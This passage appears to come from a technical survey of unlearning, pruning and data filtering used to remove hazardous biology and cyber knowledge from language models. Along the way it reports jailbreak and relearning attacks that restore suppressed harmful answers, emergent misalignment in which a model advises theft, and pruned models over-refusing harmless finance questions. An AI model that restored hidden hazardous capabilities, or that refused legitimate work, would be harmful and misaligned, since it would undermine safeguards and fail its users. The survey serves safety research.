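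The forget set consisted of the research papers from which the experts had drawn their questions for biology, and passages from GitHub on offensive techniques for cybersecurity. Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, to measure what knowledge the models kept. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU for three open models of that period.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
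|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

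In early 2024 this was a clear advance. LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, had lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by 13 points and its biosecurity score by only 4. The newer method reduced the MMLU average only slightly, but it caused large losses in the subjects closest to the forget set. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B fell to guessing level on introductory virology, which a nursing student might need, and all three models lost 20 points or more on computer security.

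This happened partly because the retain set was general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because training on similar text tended to restore what the model had just unlearned. Nothing in the loss therefore distinguished acceptable virology from harmful virology. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

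The damage to related knowledge also depended on the subject removed. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove whole MMLU subjects from Zephyr-7B. Removing economics lowered the model's accuracy on economics from 60.2% to 27.3%, but lowered its accuracy on econometrics by only about 4 points. Removing law lowered its accuracy on law from 56.7% to 27.8% and on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%.

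### Suppression in place of removal

Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was gone. Linear probes on the unlearned models' activations did barely better than guessing at the WMDP answers. An automated search for jailbreak prompts jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but extracted only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500, though they tried just one prompt on each subject. However, when they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B derives, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They acknowledged that editing three layers may obscure knowledge more than unlearn it.

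A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model on the data it was meant to forget and measures how fast the knowledge returns. If brief retraining restores the knowledge, the method only suppressed it, whereas a model whose knowledge was removed has to learn it almost from scratch. Barez and colleagues note that early work on image models already used the time or difficulty of relearning as a sign of how deep the unlearning went.

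Relearning tests are hard to interpret without a comparison. If a model recovers the removed knowledge after 200 steps of fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have uncovered knowledge that was still there, or it may have taught the facts again. Comparing the model with one trained without the forget data would show which happened, but few researchers can afford to train the second model.

Deeb and Roger got around this by making the model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, such as the years of various historical events, then retraining it on only some of them. They fine-tuned the model on a training part $T$ and measured its accuracy on the remaining test part $V$. Knowing when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain does not help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out, so if fine-tuning on one brings back the other, the second fact must still have been in the weights.

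They based this on a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the true answer been 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different. Accuracy on $V$ is a practical stand-in for this quantity.

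Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sets of facts from pretraining: historical dates, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates and skill-based items taken out. In each run the model retrained on 628 facts and faced a test on the other 157. Deeb and Roger compared gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and a third method that trains the model on incorrect answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They also unlearned the facts as plain sentences and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by damaging one format. Their measure was

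$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

For all three methods and all three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was above 88%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, the unlearned one would recover to about 62% or more, while guessing would give 25%. Retraining still recovered most of the accuracy on the forgotten dates when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that retain accuracy fell to 25%, so the retain term was not what had protected the hidden facts.

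The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then unlearned them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. Guessing alone gives about 25% if the original model knows nearly every answer, so little of the knowledge was recovered with those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they had only one such dataset. If they are right, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

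To check that their attack could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were present. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays, froze those layers, and ran unlearning on the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

A failed attack would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because retraining on $T$ might miss facts that a method had hidden separately, each in a different part of the network. The test also needs independent facts, so it cannot cover a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the next. The test therefore leaves out much of what makes a model useful for attacking computers.

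### When a step must do damage

These failures might be due to the particular methods used. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) ask when every method would have to damage the retain set, at least for one small update.

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. A small change $\Delta w$ in the weights alters the forget loss by about $g_f \cdot \Delta w$ and the retain loss by about $g_r \cdot \Delta w$. The developer wants a step that satisfies three conditions:

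$$g_f \cdot \Delta w \ge Q, \qquad g_r \cdot \Delta w \le 0, \qquad \|\Delta w\| \le R.$$

The forget loss must rise by at least $Q$, the retain loss must not rise, and the step must be short enough for the approximation to hold. Chen and colleagues prove that no such step exists if and only if

$$g_r \cdot g_f > \|g_r\|\sqrt{\|g_f\|^2 - Q^2/R^2},$$

provided that $Q \le R\,\|g_f\|$, so that a step of the allowed length can produce the required forgetting at all.

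The condition is easier to read in terms of the angle $\varphi$ between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, a step that raises the forget loss tends to raise the retain loss too. The harmless option is to use only the part of $g_f$ that is perpendicular to $g_r$, which has length $\|g_f\|\sin\varphi$. The most forgetting that a harmless step can achieve is therefore $R\,\|g_f\|\sin\varphi$, and for angles below 90° damage is unavoidable exactly when

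$$\sin\varphi < \frac{Q}{R\,\|g_f\|}.$$

The right-hand side is the required forgetting as a share of the maximum possible for a step of that length. If a developer requires half of the maximum, damage is unavoidable at angles below 30°. If they require a tenth, that threshold falls to just under 6°. When the forget and retain data are identical, the gradients coincide, the angle is zero, and any forgetting causes damage.

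Chen and colleagues use the same quantities in an unlearning algorithm. The algorithm follows only the retain gradient when that produces enough forgetting. Otherwise, it adds just enough of the forget gradient to reach the required amount of forgetting. They report better results than existing methods on image and text data.

The theorem is more encouraging than the WMDP results might suggest, because overlap rules out a harmless step only when the two gradients are nearly parallel or the developer wants fast forgetting. But it covers only one step at a time, and the gradients change during training. Chen and colleagues note that the conflict can get worse after several steps on the same forget data. The retain gradient is also an average, so a step can leave the overall retain loss unchanged while raising it on virology and lowering it on history. And because the theorem measures forgetting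 by the forget loss, it doesn't distinguish between steps that hide knowledge and steps that remove it.

### Methods for overlapping knowledge

Performance on virology and computer security suffered in the WMDP experiments partly because the retain set represented neither field. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,583 text pairs, each matching a harmful use of a dual-use concept with a benign use of the same concept. The pairs cover 68 concepts, with cybersecurity and social engineering the most common. The harmful texts came from an existing collection of unsafe model outputs, and GPT-5 wrote benign counterparts of similar length and structure. Kale and Harris fine-tuned each model on both halves and then tried to remove what it had learned from the harmful half.

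Recall scores here are ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of a reference text's wording appears in the same order in the model's output. For Qwen-2.5-3B, gradient ascent with a retain term cut recall of the harmful texts from 0.63 to 0.11, but recall of the benign texts also fell, from 0.67 to 0.18. On benign questions, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers dropped to 0.09. This was below the 0.18 measured before the model saw any of this material, so the method removed more than the fine-tuning had added. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern.

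Kale and Harris also scored contextual separation, which is the average helpfulness of a model's answers to benign questions minus the average harmfulness of its answers to harmful ones. All four unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, scored well below a model trained only on the benign half. The concept and the model affected separation more than the choice of method did.

Their evaluation protocol has no relearning test. It scores what a model writes, so it measures harmful compliance more directly than knowledge. The models also learned the harmful texts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that knowledge learned this way was the easiest to remove. Even so, the methods preserved the benign half poorly.

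A more selective method needs some way to leave shared representations alone. The arithmetic of a single layer suggests one. When a layer with weight matrix $W$ receives an input $h$, backpropagation produces an update proportional to $\delta h^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the gradient at the layer's output. If another text later produces the input $h'$, the update changes the layer's output for that text by an amount proportional to

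$$(\delta h^{\top})h' = (h \cdot h')\,\delta.$$

The disturbance is therefore proportional to the overlap between the two inputs. For a sentence about a virus, much of $h$ may encode that the text is English, scientific and mid-clause, so the update also affects other English scientific prose.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, remove this common part before making the update. They find it in both the inputs and the output gradients using principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and then erase those directions. They argue that earlier methods failed because they targeted representations that were too general. Disrupting a general representation lowers the score on the forget set, but a little fine-tuning on almost anything can repair it. When Sondej and Yang fine-tuned the unlearned models to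 test for relearning, accuracy stayed lower with their method than with the alternatives they tried.

According to Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, earlier projection methods of this kind protect general text but not the benign knowledge closest to the hazard. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) therefore starts from benign questions chosen as counterparts to the hazardous ones, such as how to verify a security patch. It records the inputs that these questions produce at a layer and finds the smallest set of directions $V_r$ that holds 95% of their average squared length. It then projects those directions out of the input before any change to the weights can act on it:

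$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - V_r V_r^{\top}).$$

If a benign input lies entirely within the protected directions, the added term is zero and the layer's output doesn't change. The remaining 5% has no such protection. In the layers Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which left plenty of room for the edit. The guarantee doesn't cover the removal of hazardous knowledge, and any hazardous knowledge that depends on the protected directions is protected too.

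Ronchetti tested OBU on four open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One version trains a small add-on to the weights by gradient ascent, with a cap on the loss. It reduced harmful compliance on paired questions from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% on Gemma-3-4B. Accuracy on the matching benign questions stayed at 100% for both models. Another version edits the weights in a single calculation. It had a small effect on WMDP cybersecurity questions, lowering accuracy by 2 points to 39.1% on Gemma and by about 7 points to 31.5% on Granite-4.2-3B.

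Ronchetti also tested whether the edited models could relearn what they had lost, by fine-tuning them on hazardous text that the unlearning had not used. A model edited by gradient ascent without the projection regained half of the lost capability within 30 steps. Models edited with either version of OBU resisted recovery for all 100 steps.

Another of Ronchetti's experiments suggests that some of the capability remains. When Qwen3.5-4B received hazardous requests directly, OBU cut its compliance from 17.9% to 1.5%. With one legitimate scientific example placed before the request, the edited model complied 15.8% of the time, well below the original model's 37.4% under the same conditions. The harmless example is unlikely to have taught the model how to carry out the attack. One hundred training steps is also a mild test for a model with public weights. Deeb and Roger tried their attack on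 RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

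## Finding separable parts inside a trained model

Gradient ascent and RMU don't rely on an understanding of how a network recalls facts. Some interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, hope that such an understanding would make edits more precise. According to Wybitul and colleagues, unlearning researchers took from interpretability the ideas that the difficulty of removing knowledge depends on where the network stores it and on how much structure that knowledge shares with knowledge worth keeping. Several groups have directly tested whether the storage location matters.

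### How a network looks up a fact

A model completes a sentence such as "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" in two stages. In the first, called lookup, certain MLP layers add information about the athlete's sport to the vector at the position of the name. In the second, called extraction, other components pass this information to the end of the sentence and turn it into a prediction.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, asked which stage a developer should edit. Researchers often locate a fact by swapping activations between a normal prompt and a corrupted one, one component at a time, and measuring how much each swap changes the answer. Guo and colleagues call this method output tracing, and they suspected that it favours the extraction stage, which many facts share. Editing that stage could stop the model from answering in one format but leave the sport in the vector,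 where a differently worded question could still reach it.

To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes on each layer's activations to predict which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays: basketball, baseball or football. They chose the MLP layers over which the probes' accuracy rose fastest, because that is where the network adds information about the sport. For a second dataset of more varied facts, they traced which MLPs most influenced the extraction components.

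Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, or to answer "golf" for everyone who plays a given sport. A retain term preserved other facts and general text. In different runs, they updated only the lookup layers, only the components that output tracing had picked out, or the whole network. The lookup edits held up best when the researchers rephrased the facts as multiple-choice questions, and also when they retrained each model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger did. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole network, and sometimes did worse.

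Knowing how the network recalls a fact therefore helped more than knowing which components affect the answer most. But these facts are among the simplest a model holds. An athlete's sport, for example, is a single attribute with a handful of possible values. Even so, the researchers had to identify the lookup layers by hand for each dataset. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model plans a laboratory procedure.

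### Does the storage location matter?

Some researchers doubt that unlearning has to take place where the network stores the knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, treated each MLP as a store of patterns. In their notation the output of an MLP is

$$M(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i,$$

where $m_i(x)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the input and $v_i$, its value vector, is the fixed pattern that the neuron adds.

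They first checked three published methods that claim to locate knowledge. For each method, they ranked the value vectors by their supposed relevance to the forget set, which was a tenth of the TOFU questions about fictitious authors. They then ran unlearning on the top 10% of vectors and, for comparison, on a random 10%. They measured success by the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, where higher is better. Random selection scored higher than the best localization method on both models, with 0.529 against 0.525 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.582 against 0.542 on OLMo2-7B.

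The methods might simply have picked the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, updating all its parameters.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors as the target region and trained the model on the forget set, updating only that region.
3. They ran unlearning twice, once on the target region and once on an equally large random region outside it.

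Knowing the right region made no measurable difference to unlearning. With one common unlearning method on Llama, the area under the curve was 0.619 for the target region and 0.625 for the random one. Across four unlearning methods (including RMU), two models and two measures of success, no difference was statistically significant, and every p-value was above 0.3.

This may be because $M(x)$ adds up the neurons' contributions, so there is more than one way to cancel any one of them. Suppose a neuron adds the vector $(0, 3)$ whenever the text mentions a certain author. Unlearning can shrink that vector to $(0, 0)$, or it can train a different neuron to add $(0, -3)$ in the same cases. The layer's output is the same either way. Lee and colleagues found something close to this. When they trained each region to reproduce the layer outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set, the random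 region did about as well as the target region.

However, the two solutions differ in what they leave in the weights. If a second neuron merely cancels the first, the original vector is still there, and a little fine-tuning that weakens the second neuron would bring the fact back. Lee and colleagues measured what the models could still produce, which would not show the difference. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) tests existing unlearning methods on parameter vectors that encode hundreds of specific concepts in two open models. The methods barely changed these vectors and, like the second neuron, mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

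In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of the same question. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictitious people from PANORAMA, an existing dataset of synthetic personal details, and divided the people into six groups. Each group was assigned a different random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could update all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the researchers knew which weights an ideal method would change.

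They scored each unlearning method by AUC, here the chance that a weight holding forget data shows more sign of the edit than a weight that does not. A score of 0.5 means the method edits indiscriminately. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. SimNPO trains the model to treat the forget answers as examples of what not to write, and it suppressed those answers very well. Two methods that try to locate the knowledge before editing it were no better at locating it and worse at making the model forget it. One of them, AlphaEdit, could not separate profiles with a similar structure, so stronger settings lowered recall of the forget and retain profiles almost equally.

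For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple method, gradient ascent with a retain term, to only the correct weights. It scored 0.915. It removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge than SimNPO and did less damage to general ability. They then fine-tuned each edited model on other people's details and asked it for the forgotten details 200 times. The model edited only at the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but the SimNPO model was equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licences.

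The results suggest that location matters little for whether a model stops giving an answer but may matter for whether the answer can come back. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because Boglioni and colleagues compared methods that differ in their loss as well as in the weights they edit, so the email result may be partly due to the loss. Lee and colleagues varied only which weights were edited. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It treats evidence about location as one input to choosing which parameters to update, and examines whether that choice should change as unlearning proceeds.

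In both experiments, the researchers also chose which weights would store the forget data. LACUNA's forget and retain profiles occupied separate weights, so the details of different people were hardly entangled in the model's parameters. A developer who trains a model in the usual way has no such guarantee, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training instead of looking for it afterwards.

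### Editing features instead of weights

A different way to look for a boundary is to break the activations down into meaningful parts. Because of superposition, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo this. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a combination of directions from a large dictionary,

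$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $K$ is usually much larger than the number of entries in $h$, and only a few of the strengths $a_i$ differ from zero for any one token. Researchers can then read the texts that activate a direction strongly and often give it a label, such as "viral infection".

If the labels are right, turning off a subject's features should remove the model's knowledge of that subject. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this idea on two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each, using the WMDP biosecurity questions. They found individual biology features that could be used to make a model fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology.

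Setting a feature to zero did not work, however. They had to push its strength below zero, which amounts to replacing the activation with

$$h' = h - (1 + c)\,a_i\,d_i, \qquad c > 0.$$

Setting $c = 0$ deletes the feature, and a larger $c$ adds a pattern that the network rarely produces by itself. If deletion leaves the answers intact, other features probably carry enough of the same information. Pushing the feature below zero may work much as RMU does, by disturbing the later layers whenever the subject comes up.

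Farrell and colleagues could remove several topics by changing several features at once, but the side effects grew and were similar to or larger than those of RMU. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the methods of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete with fine-tuning.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, were more hopeful. They also used a Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters and WMDP questions, but clamped the chosen features (fixed their strengths) only under certain conditions. This made the model worse at answering harmful questions while preserving its performance on harmless ones. These conditions serve the same purpose as the gate Cai and colleagues added to their classifiers.

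Both groups changed the model's activations as it ran, not its weights, so their edits, like that gate, only suppress knowledge even when they work perfectly. The experiments are more useful as evidence of how knowledge is organized inside the model. A single feature can be fairly specific to a biology topic, but a whole hazardous subject seems to involve many features, some of which have other uses.

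### Selecting weights by their effect

Researchers can also select weights by estimating how much each one contributes to a behaviour, without identifying what it represents. *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to separate social bias from reasoning. Its method, Selective Disentanglement Unlearning, uses a second "shadow" language model to identify the parameters that carry the bias. It then fine-tunes on unbiased data and applies the updates selectively, according to each weight's measured importance.

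They report that fairness accuracy was 14.7% better than with existing methods and reasoning performance 62.6% better. The large gain in reasoning reflects the weakness of the competing methods as much as the strength of this one, because methods that reduce bias by gradient ascent or fine-tuning can damage reasoning badly. Since the comparison is with those methods and not with the original model, it supports the claim that a selective update does less damage than an unselective one, but it does not establish how cleanly bias and reasoning can be separated.

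Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, investigated whether harmful compliance depends on individual weights that benign tasks can do without. If so, setting those weights to zero, which they call pruning, should stop a model from producing harmful answers without affecting its other abilities.

They began with 412 harmful requests and, for each one, a harmful answer written by a version of the same model whose refusals they had disabled. The loss for a pair $x$ is the negative log-probability of the answer given the request. Each weight then receives a signed importance score,

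$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right].$$

The score estimates how pruning the weight would change the loss, and it takes little compute. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes the weight by $-W_{ij}$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by $-I(W_{ij})$. For example, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.05 has a score of −0.01. Removing it would raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.01, so the weight was making that answer more likely. A positive score means that the weight was making the answer less likely, so pruning weights with large positive scores would make the model more harmful.

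A weight that helps with harmful answers may also help with everything else, so Orgad and colleagues computed scores on 412 ordinary instructions as well. Here they ignored the sign, because a weight with a strong influence in either direction may be worth protecting. They then pruned the set difference

$$S(p, q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p),$$

where $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the fraction $q$ of weights that do most to produce harmful answers and $S_{\text{benign}}(p)$ is the fraction $p$ that matter most for ordinary instructions. They chose $p$ and $q$ on validation data, looking for low harmfulness at little cost to general ability.

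Orgad and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They pruned only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

For Llama, $q$ was 0.004%, or about 320,000 weights, and $p$ was 0.07%. If pruning removed at most 80,000 weights, then most of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers also ranked high for ordinary instructions, so the method left them in place. Harmful and benign behaviour evidently share many important weights. The experiment tests whether removing the few they don't share is enough to change the model's behaviour.

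### How pruning changed harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 with a classifier that considers how willing the model is to comply and how specific and relevant the answer is. They posed held-out requests in five categories (malware, physical harm, privacy violation, hate speech and adult content) under eight kinds of attack on the models' safeguards. Pruning reduced the scores throughout.

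The size of the reduction varied with the model and the set of requests. In the most demanding of the main tests, where the model could no longer refuse, pruning lowered Llama's score on held-out requests from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, with no clear advantage for the larger one. In the same kind of test on validation requests from the collection used for pruning, pruning could reduce scores by 82% to 95% while lowering results on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by no more than 5 points. These reductions were larger partly because the requests were similar to those used to choose which weights to prune.

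General ability fell a little, with the largest drop in instruction following. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and average scores on a set of reasoning and language tests fell by 4 or 5 points.

Two controls suggest that the drop in harmfulness depended on which weights were pruned. When Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights, matched to the original set in number, size and place in the network, almost nothing changed. When they spared the highest-ranked weights and pruned the next group in the ranking, harmfulness fell by less. They claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers. The weights are not sufficient, since a model without the others would not work at all.

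Pruning the weights identified from one type of harmful request also reduced other types of harm. The researchers excluded examples that belonged to both types being compared, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when comparing malware with privacy violations. Pruning weights identified from malware requests still substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights for different harm types overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the weights that matter for TriviaQA. The model therefore appears to produce harmful answers partly through a shared mechanism, whatever their subject.

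The machinery behind harmful answers is spread widely through the network, yet it is still partly separable from benign abilities. Orgad and colleagues looked for a short run of consecutive layers in which pruning would have the full effect. They found one for refusals in all three models but not for harmful answers. For those, they needed half of the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in the Qwen models.

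### Separability after safety training

The separation between harmful and benign behaviour seems to come mostly from safety training. Orgad and colleagues pruned models from before and after this training at many strengths and plotted harmfulness against TriviaQA accuracy. If the two behaviours are separable, harmfulness drops steeply at first with little loss of accuracy, whereas if they are entangled, it falls only as accuracy falls. Pruning that lowered accuracy by at most 5 points reduced harmfulness by 47.5% in the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 92.2% in the version trained as an assistant.

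OLMo-3 allows a finer comparison because its developers published versions from successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and preference optimization trains it to favour the better of two answers. The table shows the largest reduction in the 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness within the same 5-point limit.

| Latest stage of training | Refusals working | Refusals disabled |
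|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The right-hand column matters more for separability. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more often, and much of the benefit disappeared once it could not refuse. From preference optimization onwards, pruning also impaired the model's ability to write the harmful answer. (The drop in the last row is probably not meaningful, because with a limit of 10 points the last two stages reach 94.1% and 95.6%.)

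Later checkpoints have had more training of every kind, so the sequence cannot show that safety training was the cause. Comparing different models gives some evidence. Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and with refusals disabled the reduction was only 12.2%, against 82.3% for Llama. The pretrained Qwen models were already highly separable, but they also refused some requests, which suggests to Orgad and colleagues that the pretraining data included examples of refusal. They say a controlled experiment would be needed to determine whether safety training was the cause.

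Separation also improved with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 assistants, separating the two behaviours failed at 1.5 billion parameters. It worked at 7 billion but significantly reduced general ability, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave the best results. This is encouraging for larger models, though there is no evidence beyond 32 billion parameters.

### Pruning and emergent misalignment

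Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may respond to a request for marriage help by suggesting that the user steal from their husband.

Orgad and colleagues asked whether this spread also depends on a small set of weights. They studied three narrow areas: bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and collected its answers to 1,000 further prompts. They used these answers to score the weights of the original model, pruned it, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the area of the training data.

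Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and all three areas. The pruned models learned the narrow bad behaviour as well as the unpruned ones did, so pruning had not merely blocked the fine-tuning. In most cases, pruning weights identified from one area also reduced the emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another. The side effects were less predictable than before. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, pruning based on extreme sports significantly reduced coding ability.

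Pruning the weights behind harmful compliance reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and the reductions were smaller. A model's tendency to answer harmful requests and its tendency to generalize from bad examples therefore seem to depend on largely different weights. Both tendencies are dispositions in Casper's division, and neither result involves removing facts.

### Knowledge left behind after pruning

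Pruned models retain a good deal of knowledge about harm. Orgad and colleagues tested whether the models could recognize a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it, after working around the models' new tendency to refuse even these questions. Scores for Llama's explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 on a 5-point scale, and scores for those of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Both models still recognized at least 90% of the harmful requests, but Llama now labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Apart from these false alarms, this is what a developer would want from a content moderation model.

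The false alarms are part of a wider problem with over-refusal. The researchers assembled harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to topics that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models rarely refused outright, but the 14-billion-parameter version began to apologize before helping in 73.0% of its answers. The models had lost only a few points on standard benchmarks, so those scores gave little indication of the problem.

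To find out whether the harmful knowledge was still there, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples. As measured by the classifier, this largely restored harmful answers. The recovery appeared more limited when another language model rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious person. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned models had a median rating of 9 out of 10, while the pruned models more often produced answers that were formatted as instructions but lacked the substance. Even so, by the standard of the relearning test, recovery after only 30 examples means that pruning suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

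Orgad and colleagues also applied their method to factual knowledge. They scored the weights by their contribution to the answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, protected the weights that matter for ordinary instructions, and pruned the rest at a range of strengths. In all three models, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. No setting removed much of the factual recall while leaving the unrelated ability intact. The researchers suggest that recalling facts relies on general language circuits that many other behaviours share.

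This result is the most relevant to dual-use knowledge, but it concerns trivia as a whole. Separating all factual recall from a model's other abilities may be much harder than separating virology from history, because questions on every subject presumably use the same recall machinery. A closer test would be to prune weights chosen using virology questions, with history questions used to protect the rest.

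## Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning hazardous material, whereas unlearning and pruning start from a model that has already learned it. A developer runs a classifier over the pretraining corpus, drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. With a perfect classifier, this would produce the retrained model that unlearning researchers treat as their ideal. Because the separation happens before training, superposition and shared neurons no longer matter, and success depends on whether the classifier can tell hazardous text from benign text.

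Two numbers describe how well it does so:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of hazardous documents the classifier flags, $FP$ the number of benign documents it flags, and $FN$ the number of hazardous documents it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous text but usually discards more benign text too. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, combines them in one number.

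### Anthropic's experiment on weapons-related text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried six classification methods. The one that needed the least compute looked for names from a list of sensitive terms. Another compared an ordinary language model with a "canary" trained on harmful text, and flagged documents that the canary predicted much better than the ordinary model did. The two most accurate methods relied on a written description of harmful content. One put the description in a prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

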